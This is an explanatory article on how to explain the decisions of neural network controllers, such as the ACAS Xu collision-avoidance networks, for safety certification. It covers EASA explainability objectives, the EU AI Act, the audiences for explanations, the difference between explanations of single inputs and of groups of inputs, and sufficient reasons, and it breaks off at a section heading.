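# Explaining neural network decisions for safety assurance: single inputs and groups of inputs

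## What is a learned controller, and what must be shown before it is trusted with safety?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns what the machine senses into what it does. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the more complex software that holds an airliner at its altitude. A learned controller uses a neural network, a mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training, either on data or by trial and error. Researchers have built such networks to steer and brake cars and to tell an aircraft on a collision course which way to turn. The code of a learned controller is a long series of arithmetic operations, and reading it does not reveal why a car braked. Engineers who have to vouch for the machine therefore look for explanations. Some explain a single decision, such as why the car braked at a particular moment. Others cover a whole group of inputs and describe when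 the car brakes and where it goes wrong.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes, starting with a layer that holds the inputs. Each node in a later layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Nodes in the hidden layers, those between input and output, then apply an activation function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the computation of a hidden layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the column of values in layer i, Wᵢ the grid of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ its column of biases. The output layer usually applies no activation function. The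 ReLUs keep the layers from reducing to a single weighted sum. As a result, the network's function consists of many flat pieces that meet at kinks.

A toy brake controller shows the arithmetic at its smallest. It has two obstacle sensors, whose readings a and b lie between 0 (nothing ahead) and 1 (an obstacle for certain), and one hidden node. Its output is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

and the car brakes when y is at least 0.5. While the two readings add up to less than 1, the ReLU passes its value through and y equals a + b. Once they add up to 1 or more, the ReLU gives zero and y stays at 1. So y = min(1, a + b). Readings of 0.2 and 0.1 give y = 0.3 and the car rolls on; readings of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.7 and it brakes. With each sensor fully on or fully off there are four cases:

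| a | b | 1 − a − b | ReLU(1 − a − b) | y | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The network computes a logical "or" on these four cases. In the last row, either sensor alone could switch off without changing the output.

A person can pick the toy's weights by hand, but for anything larger, training sets them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are poor. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (together, these slopes form the gradient). The algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many thousands of times. In supervised learning, the wanted outputs come with the data, as labelled examples.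 In reinforcement learning, the system has no labels. It acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that brings more reward over the long run. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) considered only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, because they thought it a reasonable first step towards certification.

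### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that alerts the crew when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a family of intended successors, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. It gives turn advisories to the aircraft that carries it (the "ownship") when another (the "intruder") is near. Its designers treated the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance, and had a computer calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid. The resulting lookup table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took over 2 GB. Modern computers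 hold that easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted something that would run on the old hardware, where they assumed they would have less than 120 MB.

Seven quantities describe a situation:

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
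| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v (own) | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v (int) | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
| a (prev) | previous advisory | degrees per second |

The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

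Julian, Lopez and colleagues made the first attempt to compress the table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They replaced its 600 million numbers with one network of about 600,000, which fits in 2.4 MB. In the 2018 paper, the single network took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory, and trained a small network on each. Each small network takes the five remaining inputs and returns five scores. It has six hidden layers of 45 nodes and about 11,000 weights and biases. The networks that Katz and colleagues later analysed are slightly bigger, with 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB. The best advisory has the highest score in the 2018 paper but the lowest in *Reluplex*.

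With the obvious loss function, which penalised only the squared error of the scores, the large network reproduced the scores well but matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues then gave a heavier penalty to errors that underestimated the best advisory or overestimated the others, and agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94%. Over all situations, most of which call for no turn, the network's advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of cases. Decision trees of up to 100 MB, which a person can at least follow branch by branch, differed in more than 6%.

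In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (a probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴), but it reversed the direction of its advice somewhat more often. These networks imitate an early prototype, and their importance is in research. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, credit them with prompting a large body of work on proving properties of neural networks. The memory problem remains. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still describe ACAS X as too big for current flight computers, the latest of which have around 512 MB. They test their own remedy on simplified open-source stand-ins.

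### What changes when nobody wrote the rules

Engineers write conventional avionics software by breaking down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system and each piece of software, then writing code to meet them. Under DO-178C, the main software standard for airborne systems, they must trace every requirement to code and every line of code to a requirement that justifies it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that learned weights break this traceability. An assessor can trace a line of code that raises an alert when an intruder comes within a set distance to the requirement for that alert. But a weight of, say, 0.37 in the fourth layer of an ACAS Xu network has that value because it lowered the loss in combination with 11,000 others. No requirement justifies it, so an assessor has no document to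 consult about what would go wrong if it were 0.36.

The requirements can also be hard to write. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that finds runways. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look in all light and weather and through every slightly faulty sensor, so the developers collect millions of images to use in place of a written description. They then have to show that the images cover the conditions the aircraft will meet. ACAS Xu is much easier to check because its table gives the wanted advisory at each grid point, and engineers can compare the network's output with it. Christensen and colleagues, who replace the table with a network, run the network on every grid point and store the right answer wherever it errs, which is at most 3% of the points in their best designs. This guarantees the right answer only at the grid points, while real sensor readings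 fall between them.

European rules set the same requirement for a learned controller as for any other avionics. Vidot and colleagues summarize it as follows: the system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The range of conditions in which a system is meant to work is its operating domain, usually called the operational design domain in aviation and driving. For the ACAS Xu stand-in, it includes intruders up to 56,000 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory while an intruder is closing in. Verification means checking, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its stated requirements. Safety assurance is the wider work of producing justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use. It often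 results in a safety case, a document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

Regulators are still working out what evidence to require when there is no traceable code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance, which is evidence that the data, training and testing produce a model that performs as required on new inputs. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as the counterpart of the development assurance that aviation already requires for ordinary software. EASA's March 2024 guidance lists two of the main difficulties as showing that a model has no unintended behaviour and the limits to how far people can understand what it does. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until August 12, would extend the guidance to reinforcement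 learning and to operations with no human present, so the rules for these uses are still drafts.

Even extensive testing can miss faults in a network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the standard reason, which is that a simulation covers a finite number of encounters, and a network is a complicated continuous function that may behave differently between them. For example, the four rows of the toy brake's table show what happens when the sensors are fully on or off, but not whether the car brakes at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. (It does not, since y is 0.4.) With two sensors, a few hundred more tests would be enough for practical purposes. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and Katz and colleagues judged that 1.5 million simulated encounters were not enough to rule out faulty behaviour.

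### One input, a group, the whole model

Vidot and colleagues suggest that explanations could restore some of the confidence lost when traceability is missing. EASA (2026) lists explainability as a separate theme beside assurance and says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. An explanation's contribution depends first on how much of the controller's behaviour it covers.

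A per-input explanation, usually called a local explanation in the literature, accounts for the output on one input. A driver who is asked why she just braked may answer that a child stepped off the kerb. For the toy controller at a = 1 and b = 0, a per-input explanation would be that it braked because sensor a read 1.

A group explanation describes behaviour over a stated set of inputs. The driver's husband might report that she brakes earlier on wet roads than on dry ones, which describes many journeys without establishing how she braked on any particular one. In the toy example, across all inputs where sensor b reads 0, the car brakes exactly when a is at least 0.5.

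When the group of inputs is the entire operating domain, the explanation is called a whole-model explanation, or more commonly a global explanation. A driving instructor attempts one when summing up how the woman drives in all weathers and on all roads. The rule that the toy controller brakes exactly when a + b is at least 0.5 is a short and complete whole-model explanation.

Nobody has such a sentence for ACAS Xu. Each ReLU either passes its value on or gives zero, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Many of these patterns can never occur, but each one that does has its own linear formula for the five scores. Katz and colleagues did prove several statements about smaller groups of inputs. One is that, within exactly specified bounds, one of the networks advises a strong right turn whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

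## Who needs an explanation, and what must it tell them?

Whether an explanation is good depends on who asks for it. The proof about intruders approaching from the left helps an engineer who must decide whether an ACAS Xu network is fit to fly, because the engineer can read a proof and has months to think. A remote pilot who has just received a strong right advisory needs to know within seconds whether an aircraft really is coming from the left, and may know nothing about neural networks.

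### Five audiences

Designers want to find out where the network goes wrong, and why, while they can still correct it. They have the whole development period, the training data and the expertise to read technical output. One example comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes an aircraft-detection network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part with much the same triangular shape. An explanation of that detection can lead a designer to the suspect shape, but only tests on many cones and helicopters will show how often the confusion occurs and whether retraining has fixed it.

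A regulator has to judge whether the system is acceptably safe throughout its operating domain, so it needs the broadest kind of group explanation. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggests that authorities ask what the boundaries of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Certification leaves time for detailed study, and an authority can call in specialists if its own staff know aviation better than machine learning. Regulators also look at single decisions. When a network fails a test, they will want to know whether the failure was isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

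Operators, the people who use the system while it is running, include pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, and in other fields doctors and drivers. They usually have to decide whether to act on a particular output, so they need a short, per-input explanation. A doctor may have several minutes to consider a recommendation, but a driver whose automated car asks her to take over must understand the reason in time to steer. Only trials with users can establish whether explanations lead operators to better decisions.

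Accident investigators begin with a single event and reconstruct the decisions that led to it. They can take months and consult any expert. Per-input explanations account for what the network did in the minutes before a crash. Investigators also have to say whether other aircraft with the same network are at risk, so they need to know how it behaves in a range of similar situations. EASA notes that an official safety investigation aims to prevent further accidents and leaves the question of who was responsible to the courts.

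The person affected by a decision, such as a patient, pedestrian or defendant, usually learns of it afterwards and lacks technical knowledge and access to the system. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that someone who wants to challenge a decision needs a per-input explanation after the event. This is right if the complaint is that the system misread one person's case, but a complaint of unfair treatment needs more than that. In their own example, COMPAS, a program that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, often wrongly gave high risk scores to black defendants and low ones to white defendants. Nobody could find that pattern from the explanation of one score, because it appears only when many scores are compared.

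| Audience | Main question | Time available | Expertise | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Where does the network go wrong, and why? | The development period | High, in machine learning | Group, with single cases as clues |
| Regulator | Is it acceptably safe across its operating domain? | The certification process | High in the domain, varied in machine learning | Group, with per-input explanations of test failures |
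| Operator | Should I act on this output? | Seconds to minutes | High in the task, often low in machine learning | Per-input during use, group beforehand in training |
| Accident investigator | What led to this event, and could it happen again? | Months | High, with outside specialists | Both |
| Person affected | Why was this decided about me, and was it fair? | Days or more, afterwards | Usually low | Per-input, but group to show unfair treatment |

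### Object, recipient and understandability

Cima and colleagues sort explanations by object, recipient and understandability. They chose not to add their own definition of explainability because they found so many conflicting ones. The object is the thing explained, which can be the system itself or one of its outputs. The recipient is a regulator, a system designer, a pilot or other operator, or an accident investigator. This list omits people affected by a decision, although Cima and colleagues describe regulators as representing the public. Understandability depends on how much time and expertise the recipient has.

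Cima and colleagues use the terms "output-level" and "system-level" instead of the usual "local" and "global", which might suggest that local explanations are minor compared with global ones. They also avoid "a posteriori", another common name for explanations of outputs, because in aviation it suggests something that happens after the flight, and a pilot may need the explanation during it. But neither of their terms clearly fits a statement such as the one about intruders approaching from the left, which covers many outputs but far less than the whole system.

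Cima and colleagues borrow three levels of understandability from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can follow the whole model, as anyone can with the toy brake controller. It is decomposable if each of its parts, such as its inputs, weights and computations, makes sense. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure works, even if they don't understand the resulting model. A small decision tree, or a linear formula with fewer than ten meaningful variables, has all three. In an ACAS Xu network, the inputs and each step of arithmetic have a clear meaning, but the weights do not.

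The list of a deterministic network's weights and operations is technically a complete system-level explanation, but a person cannot understand it. Cima and colleagues therefore argue that the training data and the statistical evidence of performance on new inputs can provide specialists with a system-level explanation instead. Output-level explanations are usually simpler because they are less general.

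Cima and colleagues expect all four recipients to use output-level explanations, and all except operators to use system-level ones. Excluding operators makes sense for a pilot in mid-flight, but a pilot in training can use system-level explanations too. EASA's later guidance describes "latent explainability", the general knowledge of a system that users acquire in training and later use to work out why it has acted. For example, a pilot might learn in training that a collision avoidance system tends to reverse its advice when the intruder turns. This is a group explanation, and it will help the pilot understand a reversal in flight.

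### Roles that overlap

McDermid and colleagues look mainly at people outside the development team and distinguish eight classes: people who receive a prediction without using the system, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. Some of these distinctions matter for safety. A wrong decision can injure a car driver, who is an end user, while a remote pilot, who is an expert user, stays unharmed on the ground but may have to answer for the outcome. Technical papers seldom mention insurers, but they can demand stricter standards of evidence than the regulator does.

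The eight classes share six purposes, according to McDermid and colleagues, and it is the purpose that largely determines the kind of explanation:

| Purpose | What helps |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whole-model explanations before deployment, per-input explanations during and after use |
| Compliance with law or good practice | Whole-model explanations to show fitness for purpose, per-input explanations to inform individuals and check performance in service |
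| Confidence in a prediction | Whole-model explanations before deployment, a per-input explanation at the moment of decision |
| Consent and control | Per-input explanations at the moment of decision |
| Challenge | Per-input explanations afterwards |
| Continual improvement | Both |

McDermid and colleagues drew up these purposes from their work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to test the links. They also point out a limit that applies to every explanation method. An explanation can show how much weight a model gave to a patient's age, but it cannot show whether that weight was justified. The people who chose the data and decided which errors to tolerate have to answer that question.

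Interviews since then suggest that the classes are less distinct than such lists imply. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarizes a study in which Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of stakeholders. At different times, the interviewees took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own. They wanted explanations of both single decisions and the system, and thought it could be useful for general explanations to refer to particular cases. They considered edge cases especially important, which help people see how a system works and where its limits are. They also valued access to the developers and to practitioners they trusted, which explanation methods do not provide.

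The engineering association IEEE takes a similar view of end users in its transparency standard, P7001. As Winikoff and colleagues describe it, the standard rates transparency to end users on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 requires general information on how the system works, level 3 requires answers to "why?" questions about specific cases, and level 4 requires answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions. General information is therefore the foundation for per-input explanations on this scale, even for people with no part in design or certification. A designer who follows Cima and colleagues strictly and gives operators only output-level explanations would probably give them too little information.

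### What EASA asks of applicants

EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning (Concept Paper, Issue 02) distinguishes two needs for explanation. Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need insight into the design, which EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. End users need understandable information on how the system came to its results, which EASA calls operational explainability. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) distinguishes three types, because it separates developers from the people who later govern and maintain the system.

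Nineteen objectives spell out these needs. The "applicant" is the company that seeks approval.

| Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01, 02 | List everyone besides end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise, and describe what each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet these needs, for the model, its outputs or both |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
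| EXP-05, 06, 07 | Have it monitor whether inputs lie within the operating domain, outputs within performance limits and confidence at the specified level |
| EXP-08, 09 | Record the results of this monitoring, and whatever data are necessary to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 | For each output relevant to a task, describe the need for explanation |
| EXP-11, 12 | Give end users clear, unambiguous explanations that help them judge whether a decision is appropriate |
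| EXP-13, 14 | Fit the level of detail to the task, situation, user and trust in the system, and let users change it where the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15, 16 | Define when explanations appear, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18, 19 | Prepare users for warnings from the monitoring, and tell them of unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

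Several of these are more like warnings than reasons. From an alert that the input lies outside the operating domain, a pilot learns not to rely on the output, but not how the network produced it. For designers and authorities, EASA asks that explanations strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. That claim covers every input in the operating domain, so explanations for individual inputs can only partly support it.

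Under the objectives for end users, the applicant decides how to balance detail against time. A long explanation may give the best understanding, but it takes attention, which is scarce in an emergency. In time-critical situations, EASA therefore sees no benefit in real-time explanations and allows them to come after the event. But if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. An explanation can include the goal of the action, the circumstances the system took into account, the weight it gave to each factor and the source of its data. EASA also mentions the assumptions behind the training, which concern the model as a whole.

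For investigators, EXP-09 is the most important objective. The recording it requires should let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and identify when communication between the system and its user had deteriorated. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in crashworthy memory. With the inputs preserved, investigators can rerun the same network and apply any explanation method, including ones developed after the accident.

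How much the end user needs depends on the division of authority between human and machine:

- At Level 1A the AI only improves the information people already use, such as a display of nearby traffic, and EASA asks for nothing beyond the existing rules on cockpit design.
- At Level 1B it may propose a diversion or a route, and the user needs an explanation to decide.
- At Level 2 human and machine work as a team, so the user needs explanations in order to cooperate with the system and, at the upper end, to negotiate with it.
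- At Level 3A the system operates on its own and a human can override it, which takes enough explanation to know when to do so.
- At Level 3B there is no end user, and operational explainability drops out.

EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to remain necessary at every level. As automation increases, explanations increasingly serve designers and investigators rather than pilots.

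EXP-17, the objective on validity, is a single sentence with no suggested means of compliance, while the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing each come with some. An applicant could therefore satisfy those other objectives with an explanation that does not accurately reflect the network. EASA does name some methods under EXP-03, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced an output, but calls them illustrative because they mostly suit image recognition. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, similarly complains that EASA's concepts for defining the operating domain have objectives but no regulatory guidelines on tools and methods.

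EASA is still developing binding rules. On November 10, 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a focus on AI that assists humans or teams up with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, explainability is one of the framework's main elements, and a second notice will connect it to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02, so the nineteen objectives in Issue 02 are a reasonable guide to what the rules will contain.

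Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on June 3, 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, Level 3 automation and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The consultations on Issue 03 and the NPA have closed, but EASA still presented both as proposals in its September 2026 conference paper and listed no second notice. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking and Issue 03 in a phase that lasts until 2027.

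### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems classified as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state how accurate the system is, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, what information it can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. Compliance will normally require information about groups of inputs, to establish the system's accuracy and limits, and about single inputs, to interpret individual outputs.

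These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Articles 13 and 14. Those two articles will therefore apply to aircraft only through aviation law. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2. Until the aviation rules are final, the guidance available to a company that wants to certify a learned controller is Issue 02.

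Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so it does not apply to an aircraft's collision avoidance or a car's brakes. Article 86 is due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself*, point out that European and British data protection law already gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. This helps a rejected job applicant, but a pedestrian injured by an automated car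 will more likely have to rely on the accident investigation and the courts.

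## How does explaining one decision differ from explaining many?

An explanation of a network's behaviour is a claim about some set of inputs, called its scope. Evidence for a claim with one scope may not support a claim with another.

### Scope

The toy brake controller brakes when its two readings, a and b, add up to at least 0.5. We can make a true claim about it at every scope. The recorded inputs in this table are invented.

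| Scope | Claim |
|---|---|
| This input | At a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the car brakes |
| Its neighbourhood | It still brakes if each reading changes by up to 0.1 |
| A region given by conditions | It brakes whenever a is at least 0.5 |
| A cluster | In a batch of similar recorded inputs, with a near 0.9 and b near 0, reading a supplies almost all of the output |
| A dataset | It braked on 212 of 1,000 recorded inputs |
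| The whole operating domain | It brakes exactly when a + b is at least 0.5 |

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines an explanation of a network f on a region A as a simple model whose outputs on A are close to those of f. For a local explanation of an input x\*, A is the set of all inputs within a distance r of x\*. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space where people intend to use the network, which corresponds to the operating domain. On this definition, even a local explanation describes a small group of inputs. If r is zero and the network's output for x\* is "brake", a model that always answers "brake" matches the network perfectly but explains nothing.

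The wording of an explanation can also widen its scope. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, describe a program that recommends whether to play tennis. They explain one recommendation by saying that the outlook was sunny and the humidity normal. Anyone who hears this will expect the same advice on every sunny day with normal humidity, so the explanation is in effect a claim about a region of inputs. They also use numbers to show that the outlook counted strongly in favour of a recommendation, humidity counted against it and wind made no difference. These numbers apply only to the day in question.

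Explaining even one decision with the word "because" implies something about other inputs. If someone says the car braked at a = 1 and b = 0 "because sensor a read 1", the listener will assume that it would have kept going if sensor a had read 0. That assumption would be wrong if both sensors had read 1, since sensor b alone would have stopped the car.

### Sampled inputs and every input

Tests support claims about how often something happens. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 inputs independently from the conditions a network will meet, and the network handles all of them without a fault. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n samples without a fault give an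 upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to a network, because engineers who count only collisions as faults will not notice needless turns. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, but the limit then depends on the subgroup's size. If only 60 of the 3,000 encounters involve an intruder from behind, the upper limit for such encounters is 3/60, or 5%.

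The limit holds only for the distribution from which the engineers sampled. If they drew all their encounters from quiet airspace, the limit does not apply to the fault rate near a busy airport. Cima and colleagues therefore hold that any guarantee on unseen data requires checking that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development.

A claim about every input in a set involves no distribution or confidence level. A single counterexample refutes it, and tests can establish it only if they include every member of the set. If the toy brake's sensors can only be fully on or off, four tests cover every input and so prove the claim. ACAS Xu has continuous inputs, so a claim about all of them requires a mathematical proof. The statement that Katz and colleagues proved about intruders from the left holds everywhere within its bounds, whether such intruders are common or rare.

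The same distinction applies to the accuracy of explanations. Engineers often explain a network with a surrogate model, a simple model such as a small decision tree fitted to imitate the network. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines a surrogate's expected error as its average distance from the network's output under a given distribution, and its worst-case error as the largest distance on any input. A limit on the worst-case error also limits the expected error under any distribution, but a low expected error does not rule out a large error on some inputs. A decision tree that agrees with a collision avoidance network in 99.9% of encounters could disagree with it in every encounter closer than 500 feet, if those encounters make up less than 0.1% of the total.

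### Scope, simplicity and faithfulness

According to research by Lombrozo, cited in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020), people tend to like simple, broad explanations. That research assumes the explanations are true. Explanations of neural networks are often approximations, so their faithfulness, or how accurately they describe the network, is a separate question. Improving an explanation's simplicity, breadth or faithfulness usually worsens one of the other two.

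For example, "the car brakes when a is at least 0.5" is simple, and it is correct whenever sensor b reads 0. If both readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is wrong on 37.5% of all inputs, because it misses the cases where a is below 0.5 but a + b is not. An engineer can restore faithfulness by limiting the scope to b = 0, or by giving up some simplicity and writing a + b instead of a. The even simpler statement "the car always brakes" is wrong on only 12.5% of inputs. But those are all the inputs on which the car doesn't brake, so this statement is useless for predicting braking failures despite its lower error rate.

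Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off on small datasets in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose one input to explain. They drew circles of different sizes around it and sampled 2,000 points inside each. For each circle, they fitted a surrogate to the network's predictions, using logistic regression, which separates the two classes with a straight line. Smaller circles generally gave more accurate surrogates. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle, so a higher value seemed to favour one class, but it was negative in the smaller circles. They then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, using fresh samples of 200 points. One coefficient still changed sign as the circle grew, so random sampling is unlikely to be the cause.

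All these surrogates explain the same decision by the same network, but whether the feature counted for or against the decision depends on the radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of radii and, if two surrogates are equally simple and accurate, choosing the one that covers more inputs.

Rao proves that any explanation simpler than the network must differ from it on at least one input. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs, so an explanation that agreed with the network everywhere would be the same function and have the same complexity. This result is hard to apply to large networks, because a network with millions of weights could still compute something simple, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The theorem does not show where the error lies or whether it is dangerous. Rao also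 proves that, at equal complexity, the worst-case error of the best explanations of neighbourhoods is on average no larger than that of the best explanation of the whole network.

The conflict disappears if people can understand the entire model, because the model is then its own explanation. Otherwise, developers can penalize complexity during training, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes, so that the finished network is easier to explain faithfully.

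### Why explanations of single decisions do not add up

An engineer with a thousand explanations of single decisions may want to average them into an explanation of the whole network. A network with one input and two hidden nodes shows what can go wrong. Let h be the height of one aircraft minus the height of another, in feet. The network computes their vertical separation:

|h| = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h).

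At h = +200, the aircraft is above the other one and the slope of the output is +1, so climbing one foot adds one foot of separation. At h = −200, the aircraft is below the other one and the slope is −1, so climbing one foot reduces the separation by one foot. Each slope correctly explains its own case, but their average is zero, which would suggest that h has no influence, although h alone determines the output.

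Averaging the sizes of the slopes without their signs gives 1, which shows that h matters. But a network that returned h itself would get the same score, so this average cannot distinguish a network that computes separation from one that computes height difference. The signed average also depends on the traffic. If h is positive in 70% of the recorded encounters, the average slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is not the slope in any encounter. A faithful summary must give the slope for each case, +1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative.

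Averages like these are still common. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) defines global SHAP values as an aggregate of the local ones over the data distribution. Methods that group attributions before summarising them can preserve more of the conditions.

### Sufficient reasons

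A different kind of explanation lists the features that were enough to settle a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, once fixed at their values, fixes the decision whatever the other features do. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, express this in a formula. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if, for every input z,

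f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

The left side is the network's decision on an input that takes the features in S from x and all others from z. If the equation holds for every x as well as every z, S is a global sufficient reason. For the brake network, with each sensor fully on or off, the smallest sufficient reasons are:

| a | b | Brakes? | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | a and b together |
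| 0 | 1 | yes | b |
| 1 | 0 | yes | a |
| 1 | 1 | yes | a alone, or b alone |

At (1, 1), sensor a alone is enough to determine the decision, because the car brakes whatever b reads. Across all inputs, neither sensor is enough alone, because the decision depends on b when a reads 0 and on a when b reads 0. The only global sufficient reason therefore contains both sensors. An engineer who looked only at the decision at (1, 1) might remove sensor b as unnecessary, and the car would then drive into any obstacle that only b can detect.

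Some researchers use the term differently. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines a global sufficient reason for a class as a condition that only inputs in that class meet. For the brake network, "a is at least 0.5" is such a condition for braking. It specifies values as well as features, and it covers a region instead of the whole domain.

### Which kind is harder to compute?

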